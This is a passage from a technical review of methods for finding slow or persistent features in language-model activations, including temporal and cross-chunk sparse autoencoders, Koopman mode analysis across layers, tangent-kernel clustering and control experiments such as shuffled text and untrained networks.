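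Luo and colleagues also retrained the two earlier designs. For the Temporal SAE on Gemma, they reproduced the original smoothness scores of 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. On Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17, but the retrained version gave 0.18 and 0.11, so the high-level features, which were supposed to be slow, were rougher than the low-level ones. R(τ) also didn't clearly separate the two groups. Retraining may therefore not preserve a preset division into slow and fast features.

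When Luo and colleagues retrained Temporal Feature Analysis, it explained only 62% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73% for an ordinary SAE. They trained it on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues had used, which could explain some of the difference. The attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis added about a billion parameters, while the Persistent SAE added about 16,000.

Others have begun to use these tools without testing them. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies Temporal SAEs to language models' written reasoning and adopts their assumption that meaning is stable across nearby tokens.

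### Predicting the next passage

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, criticise Temporal SAEs because they still have to reconstruct every token. Details of wording and formatting therefore compete with meaning for the limited number of active features. Wang and colleagues instead divide documents into passages of 32 to 512 tokens and average the activations over each passage. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs this average, much as a turn-averaged SAE does. Their Cross-Chunk SAE uses one passage to predict the average of the passage next to it:

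‖x̄_B − Dz(x̄_A)‖²

where A and B are the two passages. Training also includes the prediction of A from B.

This design is closer to the information bottleneck than the others, since its code has limited capacity and is meant to predict something else. The network processes passages A and B separately, so attention can't carry information from A into B. It also counts positions from the start of each passage, so a feature can't succeed by recording how far into the document a token is. A useful feature has to be readable from A alone and informative about B, which resembles the redundancy condition for a natural latent.

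Wang and colleagues trained their Cross-Chunk SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B, along with ordinary and Temporal SAEs for comparison. They measured a feature's persistence as the probability that it was active in both of two neighbouring passages, minus the same probability for passages from different documents. The subtraction corrects for features that are active almost everywhere. Cross-Chunk features were the most persistent and the best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common. The right passage was among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for Temporal SAEs, which did better than ordinary ones. These tests concern whole passages, so they favour SAEs trained on passages.

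Persistence was not an advantage in every test. Mean-Chunk features, which are not trained to predict anything about the next passage, were better at detecting backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They detected 66% of cases after Wang and colleagues removed obvious cues such as "wait", while ordinary and Temporal SAEs detected under 5%. Backtracking can be over in a sentence, so a method that keeps only what neighbouring passages share may well discard it. Mean-Chunk features also gave the best results when the researchers used features to steer the model's output.

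## Using depth or coupling strength in place of time

The redesigned SAEs look for features that persist from one token to the next. Other researchers have kept the mathematics of slow variables but replaced time with depth or coupling strength. With depth, each layer counts as a time step. With coupling strength, an imaginary walker hops between parts of the network, and the slow variables are the groups of parts it rarely leaves. Both approaches define "slow" precisely, but neither has yet identified a recognisable feature of a text.

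### Memory across layers

Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, treat a network as a system that takes one step per layer:

x(n + 1) = Fₙ(x(n)) + ξ(n)

Here x(n) is the vector of activations after layer n, Fₙ is the function that the next layer computes, and ξ(n) is random noise, which is zero in an ordinary network. Let qₙ(x) be the expected output of the network if its activations are x and n layers remain. Each step back from the output applies one layer's Koopman operator, which turns qₙ into qₙ₊₁.

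A projection P then replaces qₙ with a simpler function, such as its best linear fit. As in physics, the Mori–Zwanzig equation is exact and has three terms: one from the current fit, a memory term that carries along what the fits missed, and a noise term. The noise term vanishes if the output is a linear function of the last layer. For a network with two layers and no added noise, this leaves

q₂(x) = Pq₁(F₀(x)) + (q₁ − Pq₁)(F₀(x))

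where the second part is the memory. It is small if the second layer is nearly linear. Take a single neuron that computes tanh(wx), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. At w = 0.1, the best straight line misses less than a millionth of the variance, but at w = 5 it misses about 12%. Venturi and Li trained a small network with 20 neurons per layer and kept the weights of its second layer below 0.1. The part that the linear fit missed was then less than 0.1% of the size of the output function. They warn that ordinary training gives no such guarantee.

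In physics, a short memory is a sign of well-chosen variables, but in a network it can also mean that the layers do very little. Venturi and Li show that a network without memory is essentially equivalent to one with a single layer, so a network that needs its depth must have a substantial memory term, at least when the analyst keeps only simple functions like these.

Venturi and Li also prove that the memory decays exponentially with the number of layers, whatever the weights, if each layer adds enough noise. Their proof requires a lot of noise. If each neuron's output lies between −1 and 1 before the noise is added, and the noise is uniform between −b and b, then in a very wide network b has to be about 0.5 at the first layer, 1.5 at the second and 2.5 at the third. The noise soon exceeds the signal and destroys most of the information, which is why the memory fades. This condition is sufficient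 but not necessary, so a trained network without noise might still have a short memory for other reasons, but someone would have to measure the memory to find out.

### Fitting Koopman modes to a transformer

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, did not measure this memory, but they did estimate Koopman modes for individual layers of three language models. They followed the residual stream x(ℓ) at one token position from layer to layer. Attention brings in information from other positions, so they treated its update, u(ℓ), as an input from outside. They then chose a list of functions Ψ and used regression to find the matrices A and B that best fit

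Ψ(x(ℓ + 1)) ≈ AΨ(x(ℓ)) + Bu(ℓ)

This is extended dynamic mode decomposition with an added input. The eigenvalues of A describe what the layer does to each mode. A mode stays nearly the same size if its eigenvalue has magnitude near 1, shrinks if the magnitude is smaller, and grows if it is larger. The standard list had 32 functions, a mix of leading principal components and random nonlinear functions. The researchers fitted a separate A at each layer they studied.

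To check whether the eigenvalues were reproducible, they split the data into two halves from different documents, fitted A to each half, and paired the eigenvalues from the two fits as closely as possible. On all three models, the largest difference within a pair shrank as the sample grew. Their theory predicts that this difference eventually falls as M^(−1/2), where M is the number of samples, so quadrupling the data should halve it.

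| Measurement | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 12 | 26 | 36 |
| Exponent of M for the largest difference | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.51 |
| Largest correlation between the state and attention's update | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Condition number of the modes | 79 | 38 | 495 |
| Typical distance between spectra of adjacent layers, relative to sampling error | 3.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

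Qwen matched the prediction. With an exponent of −0.29, quadrupling the data reduces the difference by only a third. Even for Qwen, the median difference shrank with an exponent of −0.34, more slowly than the largest difference.

Even a reproducible spectrum can depend on the chosen functions as well as the network. The theory defines the spectrum for the two together and requires the functions to be closed, meaning that their values at the next layer are combinations of their present values and the input. Real lists of functions are only approximately closed, and more data can't remove the resulting bias. The spectrum also depends on how attention is treated. The network computes attention's update partly from the same residual stream, so the update isn't really an outside input. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the update that the current state could explain, the spectra moved by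 five to nine times the sampling error.

The researchers also compared three copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random initial weights. Every pair of copies differed on their test, the closest by 4.6 times the sampling error. Part of this difference may come from fitting a separate list of functions to each copy. The spectra of copies tended to be closer than those of different models, so the spectrum carries some information about the architecture, but it can't yet be used to show that two networks learned the same thing.

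One mode did have a clear interpretation. The residual stream gets longer with depth, and adding the logarithm of its length to the set of functions produced an eigenvalue close to the measured growth per layer. For GPT-2 small, the eigenvalue was 1.137 and the growth factor was 1.111. This mode is a collective variable of the network, but it carries no information about the text.

### Removing modes from a known circuit

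To find out whether the modes correspond to anything the network uses, Dhor and Chen tested GPT-2 small on indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". This is a good test case because earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads produce the behaviour. The network's preference for the right name is that name's score minus the other's, before the scores are converted to probabilities. Over 4,096 prompts, this difference averaged 3.23, or odds of about 25 to 1 in favour of the right name.

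The researchers selected the modes that contributed most to this difference and removed them from the residual stream at layer 9:

| Directions removed | Koopman modes | Principal components | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% of the preference lost | 60% | 7% at most |
| 32 | 41% | 67% | 7% at most |

Removing eight modes lowers the odds to about 11 to 1, while removing eight principal components lowers them to less than 4 to 1. The modes therefore matter to the behaviour, but removing principal components, which ignore the dynamics, affects it more. Part of the gap may reflect how much each method removes, since the top eight principal components contain more variance than any other eight directions.

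The researchers chose the modes by their contribution to the answer, not by their eigenvalues, so the experiment didn't test slowness. The result is less encouraging for finding features through slow modes, because even modes selected with knowledge of the behaviour did not isolate the circuit. The heads that copy the correct name write to a small part of the residual stream, and 96 of the 128 available modes had an alignment of only 0.26 with it, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace.

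The selection was also unstable. When the researchers repeated it on independent samples of data, the subspaces spanned by the top 16 modes had a median agreement of only 0.29. A method can therefore recover the eigenvalues reliably without consistently identifying which modes form the circuit.

An experiment with SAEs gave a similar result. Dhor and Chen trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an added penalty that pushed their features towards being closed from one layer to the next. This made the spectrum 41% more reproducible, but the average similarity between the features of SAEs trained from different random seeds fell from 0.53 to 0.43.

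### Why large directions and lasting modes differ

Principal components and Koopman modes can disagree even in a system with two variables. Suppose a layer changes a and b as follows, with fresh noise of variance 1 added to each:

a′ = 0.9a + 4b

b′ = 0.5b

Once this system settles, the variance of a is about 301 and that of b is only 1.3. The first principal component is therefore almost exactly a, and the second is almost exactly b.

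The modes differ from the principal components. Each layer multiplies the pattern (a, b) = (1, 0) by 0.9 and the pattern (10, −1) by 0.5, without changing the shape of either. These patterns are less than six degrees apart, whereas principal components are always perpendicular. The slow variable, whose expected value decays by a factor of 0.9 per layer, is a + 10b. It gives b ten times the weight of a, although b has a tiny share of the variance, because later layers amplify b so strongly.

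Dhor and Chen prove that the two sets of directions can coincide only if the matrix is normal, meaning that its modes are perpendicular. The condition number of the modes measures how far a matrix is from normal. It is 1 for a normal matrix and about 20 in this example. The fitted values in the table range from 38 to 495, so the modes of all three transformers must differ from the principal components of the corresponding linear model. The theorem assumes a stable system driven by uncorrelated inputs, which real attention doesn't provide, and it doesn't predict which set will be more useful.

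The example suggests that the answer depends on distance. One layer later, a typical value of a contributes 3.4 times as much to the new a as a typical value of b does. Nine layers later, the ratio is 1.5. Dhor and Chen looked for this effect by predicting the residual stream k layers ahead from a limited number of directions in the current one. They scored each set of directions from 0, for the best possible choice, to 1, for a random one. The advantage of principal components over Koopman modes shrank from 0.48 one layer ahead to 0.12 nine layers ahead.

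The advantage never reversed, so there is no evidence that Koopman modes are better for carrying information through a network. A comparison of the two sets' effects on behaviour over longer distances was inconclusive because twelve layers were too few.

### What "slow" means over a few dozen layers

Twelve layers are also very few for an argument based on timescales. A disturbance in the box of gas took ten billion collision times to spread over a centimetre. In a transformer, the fastest process takes about one layer and no process can be observed for more layers than the network has, so the widest measurable gap is a factor of 12 to 36. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 at every layer would retain 28% of its strength after GPT-2 small's 12 layers but only 2% after Qwen's 36, so the same eigenvalue could count as slow in one model and fast in the other.

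In all three models, the spectra of adjacent layers also differed by more than sampling error could explain. Fitting each layer separately reduced the prediction error by 16% to 39% compared with using one matrix for all layers. When the matrices differ, the eigenvalues at one layer don't determine what survives several layers. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers, moves the result into the second position and leaves zero in the first. The next layer doubles it again and moves it back. Each layer's matrix has only zero eigenvalues, which would normally mean that nothing lasts, but together the two layers multiply the first number by four. The residual stream makes such an extreme case unlikely, because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Still, an analyst who wants to know what persists from layer 3 to layer 9 should fit that transition directly.

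Attention gathers information about slow features of a text, such as its topic, from earlier words. Dhor and Chen's equation treats attention as an outside input, represented by B and u, so the modes of A can show how long this information lasts once it has arrived, but not how the network collected it.

Even an eigenvalue of 1 along depth is weak evidence that the model tracks a feature, because the residual stream preserves any direction that no layer writes to. Persistence across tokens at least requires something in the text, or in how the network handles positions, to stay the same.

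### A random walk on a similarity kernel

Coupling strength avoids the problem of too few steps, because the steps belong to an imaginary random walk that can be any length. The walk is built from a kernel, a table K in which each entry measures how strongly two items (inputs, neurons or weights) are connected. Rescaling the table's rows turns it into a random walk, as in diffusion maps. The walker moves easily between strongly connected items and rarely crosses a weak connection, so a tightly connected group acts like a molecule's stable shape.

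Take four states that form two pairs. At each step, the walker has a 98% chance of ending up in its current pair and a 2% chance of crossing to the other, and it is equally likely to land on either member. The transition probabilities are

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

This matrix has four modes:

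| Eigenvalue | Values on states 1, 2, 3, 4 | What the mode describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | The constant function |
| 0.96 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | The difference between the pairs |
| 0 | 1, −1, 0, 0 | The difference between states 1 and 2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1, −1 | The difference between states 3 and 4 |

After one step, the walker's position carries no information about which member of a pair it started from. Information about the starting pair decays much more slowly, with a timescale of −1/ln 0.96, or about 24 steps, so the pair is the slow variable.

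PCCA+, Deuflhard and Weber's 2005 algorithm from the earlier peptide example, recovers the pairs from the modes. It first counts the eigenvalues close to 1. Here there are two, followed by a wide gap, so the method looks for two groups. It then uses each state's values in those two modes as coordinates, which places states 1 and 2 at (1, 1) and states 3 and 4 at (1, −1).

These two points are the ends of a line segment. With three groups they would be the corners of a triangle, and with four the corners of a tetrahedron. PCCA+ finds the corners and describes every state as a mixture of them. If ψ is the value of the slow mode, the memberships here are

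χ₁ = (1 + ψ)/2 and χ₂ = (1 − ψ)/2

States 1 and 2 therefore belong entirely to the first group, and states 3 and 4 to the second. If we added a fifth state with equal connections to both pairs, its value in the slow mode would be 0 by symmetry, and it would belong half to each group. An older version of the method assigned states by the sign of ψ alone, so a little noise could put such a state in either group.

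The last step is to compute the walk between groups:

M_c = (χᵀDχ)⁻¹ χᵀDMχ

Here M is the original matrix, χ is the table of memberships, and D has the long-run probability of each state along its diagonal. For the two pairs, this gives a 98% chance of staying in the same pair and a 2% chance of crossing to the other. The small matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.96, so it keeps the slow mode exactly and discards the two fast ones. An analyst could apply the method again to the small matrix to build a hierarchy of groups.

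All this depends on a clear gap. If the chance of crossing were 30%, the second eigenvalue would be 0.4 and its timescale about one step. The pairs would still exist in the table of connections, but they would barely affect the walker's path.

### Grouping by the neural tangent kernel

A 2026 post on the blog Fruit of Preterition proposes using PCCA+ on the neural tangent kernel of a trained network. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, this kernel is the inner product of two gradients:

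Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ)

where f is the network's output and each gradient lists how much that output would change if someone adjusted each weight. The entry is large if a small training step on one input would also change the output on the other. A group that the walker seldom leaves would then be a set of inputs that the network handles with much the same weights.

The same gradients also give a kernel between weights, which measures how similarly two weights affect the outputs across the data. Both kernels come from the same table of derivatives, so they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The post proposes using this to describe each group both by the inputs it concerns and by the weights that process them, but reports no experiments.

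The post lists several weaknesses in its approach. The kernel is a fixed table of connections with no dynamics, so the random walk on it is a modelling choice, and the walk's timescales don't describe anything the network does. Turning the kernels into random walks also disturbs their shared eigenvalues. The resulting groups would reflect correlations, and only an intervention could show that the network uses them. Finally, the comparison with renormalization lacks a fixed point, the part of the theory that explains why different systems behave alike.

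Another difficulty is that inner products of gradients can be negative, but probabilities can't. One option in the post is to use the absolute value of the cosine between two gradients. Two inputs with exactly opposite gradients would then count as perfectly connected, although training the network to raise its output on one would lower it on the other. Grouping such inputs may make sense in a search for circuits, because they depend on the same weights, but it could merge a property with its opposite in a search for features.

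The kernel between weights may be especially hard to divide because it averages over all inputs, and the same weight might work with one set of weights when the network reads a handwritten 3 and with another set when it reads an 8. The post therefore suggests grouping the inputs first and then computing a separate kernel for each group. If the separate kernels have no clearer gaps than the combined one, averaging was not the problem. Researchers could test this on a small image classifier. It would be much harder on a language model, since a full kernel between weights for Pythia-160M would have about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ entries.

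"Slow" has another meaning when the tangent kernel describes training. If the kernel stays nearly constant, gradient descent on a squared error reduces the error along each eigenvector as e^(−ηκt), where κ is the eigenvalue of the original kernel, η the learning rate and t the training time. The network therefore learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues fastest, whereas in the random walk the largest eigenvalues belong to the slowest modes. An analyst who ranks features by "the top of the spectrum" has to specify which spectrum.

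The spectrum of this kernel can also provide collective variables for training. The University of Stuttgart's *Collective variables of neural networks* (2025) follows the kernel's trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and its entropy, which is low when a few eigenvalues dominate. In small networks, the entropy mostly fell during training, which the researchers call information compression. In deep networks it rose, and they interpret this "structure formation" as the creation of representations beyond those present at the start. They report these patterns across many architectures, including transformers. The two numbers summarise the history of a whole network, so they can't identify the individual features that a finished network tracks.

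### Scale-aware interpretability

The tangent-kernel proposal responds to scale-aware interpretability, a research agenda that Greenspan and colleagues published in February 2026. They want methods that find the scales at which a network naturally organises information, determine which features are relevant at each scale, and show when an analyst can safely ignore the finer details, ideally with a bound on the error.

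They distinguish the coarse-graining a network performs from the one an analyst's tool imposes. For example, a small SAE may have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. The SAE's size sets the resolution of its description, but the network may organise the same information at a different resolution, which a good tool would match.

The agenda's third and most ambitious aim is to guarantee that no change confined to the discarded directions can alter a chosen output by more than a stated amount. This is much stronger than showing that the discarded directions are unimportant on average. Suppose an analyst of Gemma-2-2B keeps 8 of the 2,304 directions in the residual stream, and each of the others can change a particular word's score by at most 0.01. If the effects add up, the 2,296 discarded directions could together change the score by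 about 23, enough to reverse almost any prediction. A guarantee therefore needs a bound on their combined effect.

Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that much is missing, including a scale for ordering a network's variables. Physicists can usually order variables by length or energy. For networks, the candidates include context length, depth and the eigenvalues of a kernel, which may give different orderings. A language model may keep track of the speaker or the topic over a long text, but such variables need not come first in a kernel's spectrum. Renormalization also requires rescaling after each step. In physics, the units of measurement determine how to rescale, but the rule for networks is unknown.

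The agenda therefore requires two things that don't exist yet. One is a toy model that shows how features combine and change with scale, probably trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy. The other is a general tool that extracts such a hierarchy from real networks, the way SAEs extract features at a single resolution. Researchers have parts of both, but Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest models and that guarantees proved in simple cases may weaken in realistic ones.

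They also warn about what physicists call dangerously irrelevant variables, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. The variable b in the earlier two-variable example poses a similar risk, because an analyst who ranked directions by variance would discard it even though it has the greatest influence, per unit, on the later layers.

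## Where the analogy fails and how to test it

Unlike a sealed box of gas, a network processing text receives a new input at every step, never quite settles into a steady state, and may have no wide gap between its slow and fast variables. It also uses only some of the information it contains, and it can represent more features than it has dimensions. Any of these differences can make a search for slow variables go wrong, but most of them suggest an experiment that would reveal the mistake.

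### Slow inputs and slow networks

A direction in the activations can be slow because the network retains information or because the input changes slowly. Take a single unit that keeps a fraction a of its value at each step and adds an input x:

h(t) = a h(t − 1) + x(t)

Let x be a random sequence like those used earlier to illustrate the information bottleneck, with correlation ρ from one step to the next. Successive values of h then have correlation

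(a + ρ) / (1 + aρ)

Swapping a and ρ leaves this unchanged, and the same is true at every longer lag. A unit that forgets everything at once but reads an input with ρ = 0.95 has exactly the same correlations as a unit that keeps 95% of its value and reads pure noise. No method based on the unit's lagged correlations can tell them apart, so the analyst also has to look at the input. There are four possibilities:

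| | Slow in the activations | Fast in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Slow in the input | The topic of a document, or any slow signal that an untrained network passes on | A topic that the network records only at the ends of clauses |
| Fast in the input | A cue that appears once and matters twenty steps later | The identity of the current word |

A recurrent network has to hold the cue in its hidden state for all twenty steps, so the cue becomes slow inside the network. The running total in the sentiment networks is slow for the same reason. A transformer can instead leave the cue in the activations at its original position and use attention to retrieve it twenty tokens later. The activations in between need not contain the cue, so a search for slow directions could miss information that the transformer can retrieve perfectly.

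An untrained network can produce the opposite error. Suppose its first layer multiplies the input by a random invertible matrix W. The covariance matrices used in TICA, C(0) and C(τ), become WC(0)Wᵀ and WC(τ)Wᵀ, but the eigenvalues stay the same. TICA therefore finds the same slow timescales in the layer as in its input, although the layer has learned nothing.

Outside forces also act on the speck of dust, which is under constant bombardment, and the analysis can account for a network's input by including it in the equation. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* approximates each new hidden state with two matrices, one for the effect of the previous state and one for the effect of the current word. The eigenvalues of the first matrix describe the network's own memory. In the one-unit example, a regression of h(t) on both h(t − 1) and x(t) recovers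 a, whatever the value of ρ. A transformer has no single previous state, so an analyst would have to vary the text instead, for example by following a cue with neutral sentences and measuring how long any trace of the cue remains.

A topic that changes slowly in both the text and the activations can still be a tracked feature. The source of the slowness matters mainly for the claim that training produced the slow direction.

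### Lasting information and useful information

A feature's lifetime is a poor guide to its importance, as negation shows. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the hidden state away from the line that stores the running total. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variance in these pushes, and the effects decayed with average timescales of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. The pushes also lay outside the top two principal components, and they turned up only in a search for words that changed the network's response to the next word.

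Removing the small subspace containing these effects at every token lowered accuracy by roughly four percentage points, about as much as shuffling the words did. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

Many slow units also have no known use. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) studied LSTMs, recurrent networks whose units have adjustable gates that control how quickly they forget, and identified a small set of units with long timescales. Earlier research had established what a few of them do for long-range grammar, but the function of almost all the others was unknown, and some may do nothing.

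*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explains why activations alone can't show which features a model uses. It distinguishes "features of the activations", which help to describe the numbers in a layer, from "features of the model", which the network's later computations use. One of its examples is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². The next layer uses only one combination of the ten, and the other nine dimensions are by-products. If x changes slowly, so do all ten neurons. A search for slow directions would then return several directions related to x, without showing which one the network uses.

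The post suggests adding information from other layers or from the weights. For example, an analyst could rank slow directions by how strongly the output responds to them. This would remove slow directions that the network ignores, but it wouldn't recover a fast feature that the search had already discarded. So slowness is better for proposing candidate features than for producing a complete list.

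### A continuous range of timescales

Greenspan and colleagues treat a gap between slow and fast variables in networks as a hypothesis to test. Measurements of text have so far shown little sign of such a gap.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each token appears n positions after each other token, compared with chance. The strongest correlation in the resulting table fell roughly as n^(−0.88) in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and as n^(−0.94) in Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia exponent holds only up to about 32 tokens, where the curve bends.

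The measured timescale of a power law grows with the lag. If a correlation decays with an exponent of 0.88, its rate of decay at lag n is 0.88/n, so the timescale is about 11 tokens at a lag of 10 and 114 at a lag of 100. The exponent also varies with the text and the measure. For weak correlations, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so an exponent of 0.88 would make it fall roughly as n^(−1.8). The mutual information between characters of web text falls far more slowly, with the exponent of 0.12 reported earlier.

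Trained networks seem to inherit this spread. A power law is a sum of many exponentials, so a network can approximate it with units that forget at different rates. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) derives the distribution of forgetting times this requires and reports that trained LSTMs had it. Networks forced to follow this distribution performed better, especially over very long timescales. The learned timescales in Persistent SAEs also vary continuously, so Luo and colleagues had to choose the boundary between "slow" and "fast" features.

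The evidence for a continuum is not conclusive. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of the entropy of text converge extremely slowly, so an apparent scaling law could result from limited data. The answer may also depend on the kind of text. Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions of poetry, unlike those of web text, seemed to stop improving beyond a certain context length.

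A single conserved quantity can also produce a power law. Suppose someone predicts each flip of a coin from the previous flips, and the coin's bias is fixed but unknown. After K flips, the remaining uncertainty about the bias adds about 0.72/K bits to the expected loss on the next prediction, which is a power law even though the only hidden variable never changes. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to text and attributes the slow improvement in prediction to growing certainty about the document's "effective grammar". The theory fits measurements on several models and kinds of text well. However, the Qwen and Llama models continue to improve over the last fivefold increase in context, where the theory's predicted curve is close to levelling off. A hidden variable that never changed would also make the mutual information between characters level off at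 a constant as the distance between them grows, whereas in web text it continues to fall.

Even without a gap in the text, the amount of training data limits how slow a learned feature can be. Cagnetta and colleagues reason that a model can use a correlation only if it exceeds the sampling noise in the training data. With P tokens of data, the noise is about P^(−1/2) and the correlation at lag n is about n^(−β), so the longest usable lag grows as P^(1/(2β)). With β = 0.88, a lag ten times longer requires about 58 times as much data. The resulting prediction of how quickly a model improves with more data agreed well with their experiments. Those experiments reached lags of only a few tens of tokens, so the formula may not hold for the largest models.

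When no gap separates the slow variables from the fast ones, the best approach is to choose variables by how well they predict the text at a stated distance, as Schmitt and colleagues do. An analyst can then report which features help predict the text 100 tokens ahead without claiming that the list has a natural cutoff.

### No steady state

TICA and slow feature analysis average over all positions in a text, which makes sense only if the statistics are the same throughout. Lubana and colleagues found that in two language models, the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart depended on where in the text the pair was, unlike in an artificial signal they constructed to be stationary.

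This can create spurious slow variables. Suppose an activation contains only the token's position and noise. The position term rises steadily from the start of every document to the end, and the noise is independent at each token, with the same variance as the position term. In a long document, the activation's correlation is about 0.5 at a lag of one token and almost 0.5 at a lag of ten. The implied timescale therefore rises from 1.4 to 14 tokens, in proportion to the lag, as it would for a power law.

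The solution is to subtract the average activation at each position, taken over many documents, instead of one overall average. This removes what all documents have in common at token 100, for example, and keeps what differs between them, including the topic. VAMP uses separate covariance matrices for the earlier and later measurements, so an analyst can also pair token 100 with token 150 in every document and avoid averaging over positions.

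Removing all effects of position would sometimes discard part of what the network learned. The sentiment network starts each review in a state that acts much like the word "extremely", so it gives extra weight to the opening words. Removing this effect made the network misclassify 68 more test reviews, lowering its accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, while removing a random two-dimensional subspace had no effect. The last words of a review also count for more, because a word's initial impact takes around 50 tokens to settle. These effects are small, but a method that assumes a steady state can't represent them.

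### More features than dimensions

Like linear ICA, TICA can't return more directions than the activation vector has entries. Many researchers think language models represent far more features than that, an arrangement called superposition. It works because only a few features are active at once, so their directions can overlap without much interference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of this kind, with 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. TICA would do badly on such data. If the features are independent and equally strong, the squared correlations between each feature and its best linear readout add up to 100, the number of dimensions, so they average 100/3,200, or about 3%. The other 97% of a readout's variance, on average, is interference from other features.

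Suppose that 160 of the features are slow, with a correlation of 0.95 from one token to the next, and the rest are fast, with a correlation of 0.1. A standard result on random matrices places nearly all of TICA's 100 eigenvalues between 0.10 and 0.23, and the spectrum has no gap separating slow features from fast ones. The slowest mode would seem to last less than one token, although the slow features last about 20.

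SAEs can do better because they use the fact that few features are active at once. One could find features with an SAE first and then measure their persistence, but Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs often fail to recover the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. This approach may therefore miss features that are persistent but rare, such as one for alpine ecology, which may last for pages but appear in few documents.

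Persistent SAEs use one of the designs that did badly in this test. The problem may be less severe for them, because their dictionary for Gemma-2-2B is only about seven times as large as the activation vector, compared with 32 times in the artificial data. Slow features may also be stronger than average, which would make them easier to read. Not every readout can be 97% interference, since linear probes for topic often work well.

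### Shuffled text

Suppose an analyst has found a slow direction in a language model and believes that it represents the topic. The cheapest check is to break up the text. Different kinds of shuffling remove different things:

- Shuffling the words within a document destroys grammar but keeps the topic.
- Shuffling the sentences within a document keeps grammar and topic but destroys the order of events.
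- Combining sentences from different documents leaves only what persists within a sentence.

A topic direction should remain slow under the first two and lose its long-range persistence under the third. But shuffled text is unlike the training data, so the network may behave oddly for unrelated reasons.

Shuffling the pairs avoids this problem. The analyst runs the network on ordinary documents, then pairs the activation at token 100 of one document with the activation at token 150 of another. Any correlation that remains must come from position or chance. Luo and colleagues used a similar control when they tested whether earlier features help reconstruct later activations. The improvement disappeared when the earlier features came from unrelated documents.

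### An untrained network

The same analysis should also be run on a network with the same architecture and random weights, to check whether the results depend on training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They scored each feature with a description test similar to the earlier one for Persistent SAEs. Trained and random networks often got similar scores, especially among the larger models. In a further control, which gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

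One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring method, because a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe and check. Another measurement by Heap and colleagues supports this explanation. Features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones, and they cite a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in the trained networks.

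A search for slow directions needs this control because an untrained attention layer can already supply a slow, topic-like signal. At typical starting weights, attention gives roughly equal weight to every earlier token, so its output is close to a running average. Even if the words are random, the average at token 100 has a correlation of 0.91 with the average at token 120. With real text, the average also reveals the topic, because it reflects which words have appeared. In the residual stream, the much stronger signal from the current word would partly hide this slow signal.

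Heap and colleagues used two kinds of random network, one with the model's actual starting weights and one with new random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Both are worth trying because larger weights can make attention less uniform. If a direction is equally slow in an untrained network, training didn't make it slow. The trained network may still use that direction, but only an intervention can show whether it does.

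### Matched directions and repeated searches

A slow direction also needs competitors. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or allowed them to move only slightly:

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Versions with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
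| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these versions let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which in thousands of dimensions leaves considerable room for learning. Even so, the last row shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

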